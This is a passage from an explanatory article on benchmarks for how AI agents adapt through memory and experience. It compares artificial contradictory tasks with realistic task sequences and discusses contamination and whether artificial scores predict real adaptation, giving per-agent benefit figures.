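Experience mainly saved time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline that lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first working solution after 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7, but its final solutions were hardly better. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with a substantial advantage of 7.6 points.

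The researchers also replaced the agents' memories with summary cards from either the same series of problems or an unrelated one. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents in this test but slowed their later progress. The fourth, Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern. In some runs, agents doing ordinary research work applied an old lesson where it no longer held, which is the kind of error that contradictory tasks should expose.

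### Combining control with realism

The two kinds of design have different strengths.

| | Artificial contradictions | Realistic sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The designer knows the correct answers and can calculate the static ceiling | The answer key may contain errors, and the best possible score is sometimes an estimate |
| Contamination | Every test can use new mappings | Models may have seen the source material |
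| Cost | A program can generate thousands of tasks | Experts have to write or review each task, and runs can be expensive |
| Relevance | Uncertain | The work resembles real use, but the correct answers may never change |

Contamination affects even carefully built realistic tests. The software problems in Continual Learning Bench come from SWE-bench, a public collection of real bug reports and fixes, so a model may already know the projects. The gain measure gives some protection, because prior knowledge raises a system's score both with and without memory. But prior knowledge also leaves the system less to learn, so a system that learns well can show little gain.

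The database migration and the test in which office tools silently stop working both add a controlled change to realistic work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) pairs ordinary command-line tasks with altered versions and checks their realism. Such pairs let researchers compare the same agent on nearly the same work, with and without the change.

### Do artificial scores predict realistic ones?

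No published study appears to have tested whether scores on contradictory tasks predict how well models adapt in real use. The closest evidence comes from research on long documents. *HELMET* (2024) compared 35 models on simple artificial tasks, such as finding one fact hidden in a long text, and on more realistic ones. None of the artificial tasks had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. Harder versions with distracting facts predicted realistic performance better, partly because the models' scores were more spread out. *CoPE* (2026) found the same weakness in easy tasks, as the methods it compared all scored nearly 100% on some artificial tests but differed substantially on realistic ones.

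Benchmarks of all kinds tend to rank the same models highly, so an adaptation test could seem to predict real adaptation, with a correlation near 0.8, even if it measured only general ability. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks that covered subjects from academic knowledge to paid professional work. General ability alone could produce that figure. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.89 with general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79.

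Qin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between artificial and real data, because the same agents worked on both. Three of their artificial series reuse the same inputs with a different target rule for each problem, so the problems contradict each other. Five other series use separate real datasets. The comparison omits the ninth series, in which agents had to find the equations behind generated data. The table gives the average benefit of experience on a measure that rewards finding good solutions early.

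| Agent | Artificial, same inputs with new rules | Real forecasting data | Real tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +38 | −1 | +23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22 | +14 | +42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +17 | +4 | −13 |
| GPT-5.4 | +17 | −9 | about +2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5 | +11 | +2 |

Kimi K3 benefited most on the artificial problems but not at all on forecasting. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest benefit on the artificial problems and the second largest on forecasting. Scores on the artificial problems agree better with the results on tabular data. Five agents are too few to establish a pattern, and most of the figures come from a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the benefit varied by up to 7 points.

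A proper test would need many more models and a way to remove the effect of general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) did this for tests of common sense. It checked whether common-sense scores improved predictions for unfamiliar model families after accounting for model size and results on other benchmarks, and found them an uneven guide to performance on practical language tasks. The same analysis for adaptation would need a realistic test in which some correct answers change and others don't. The Wikipedia questions have that form, but the results published so far cover only one model.
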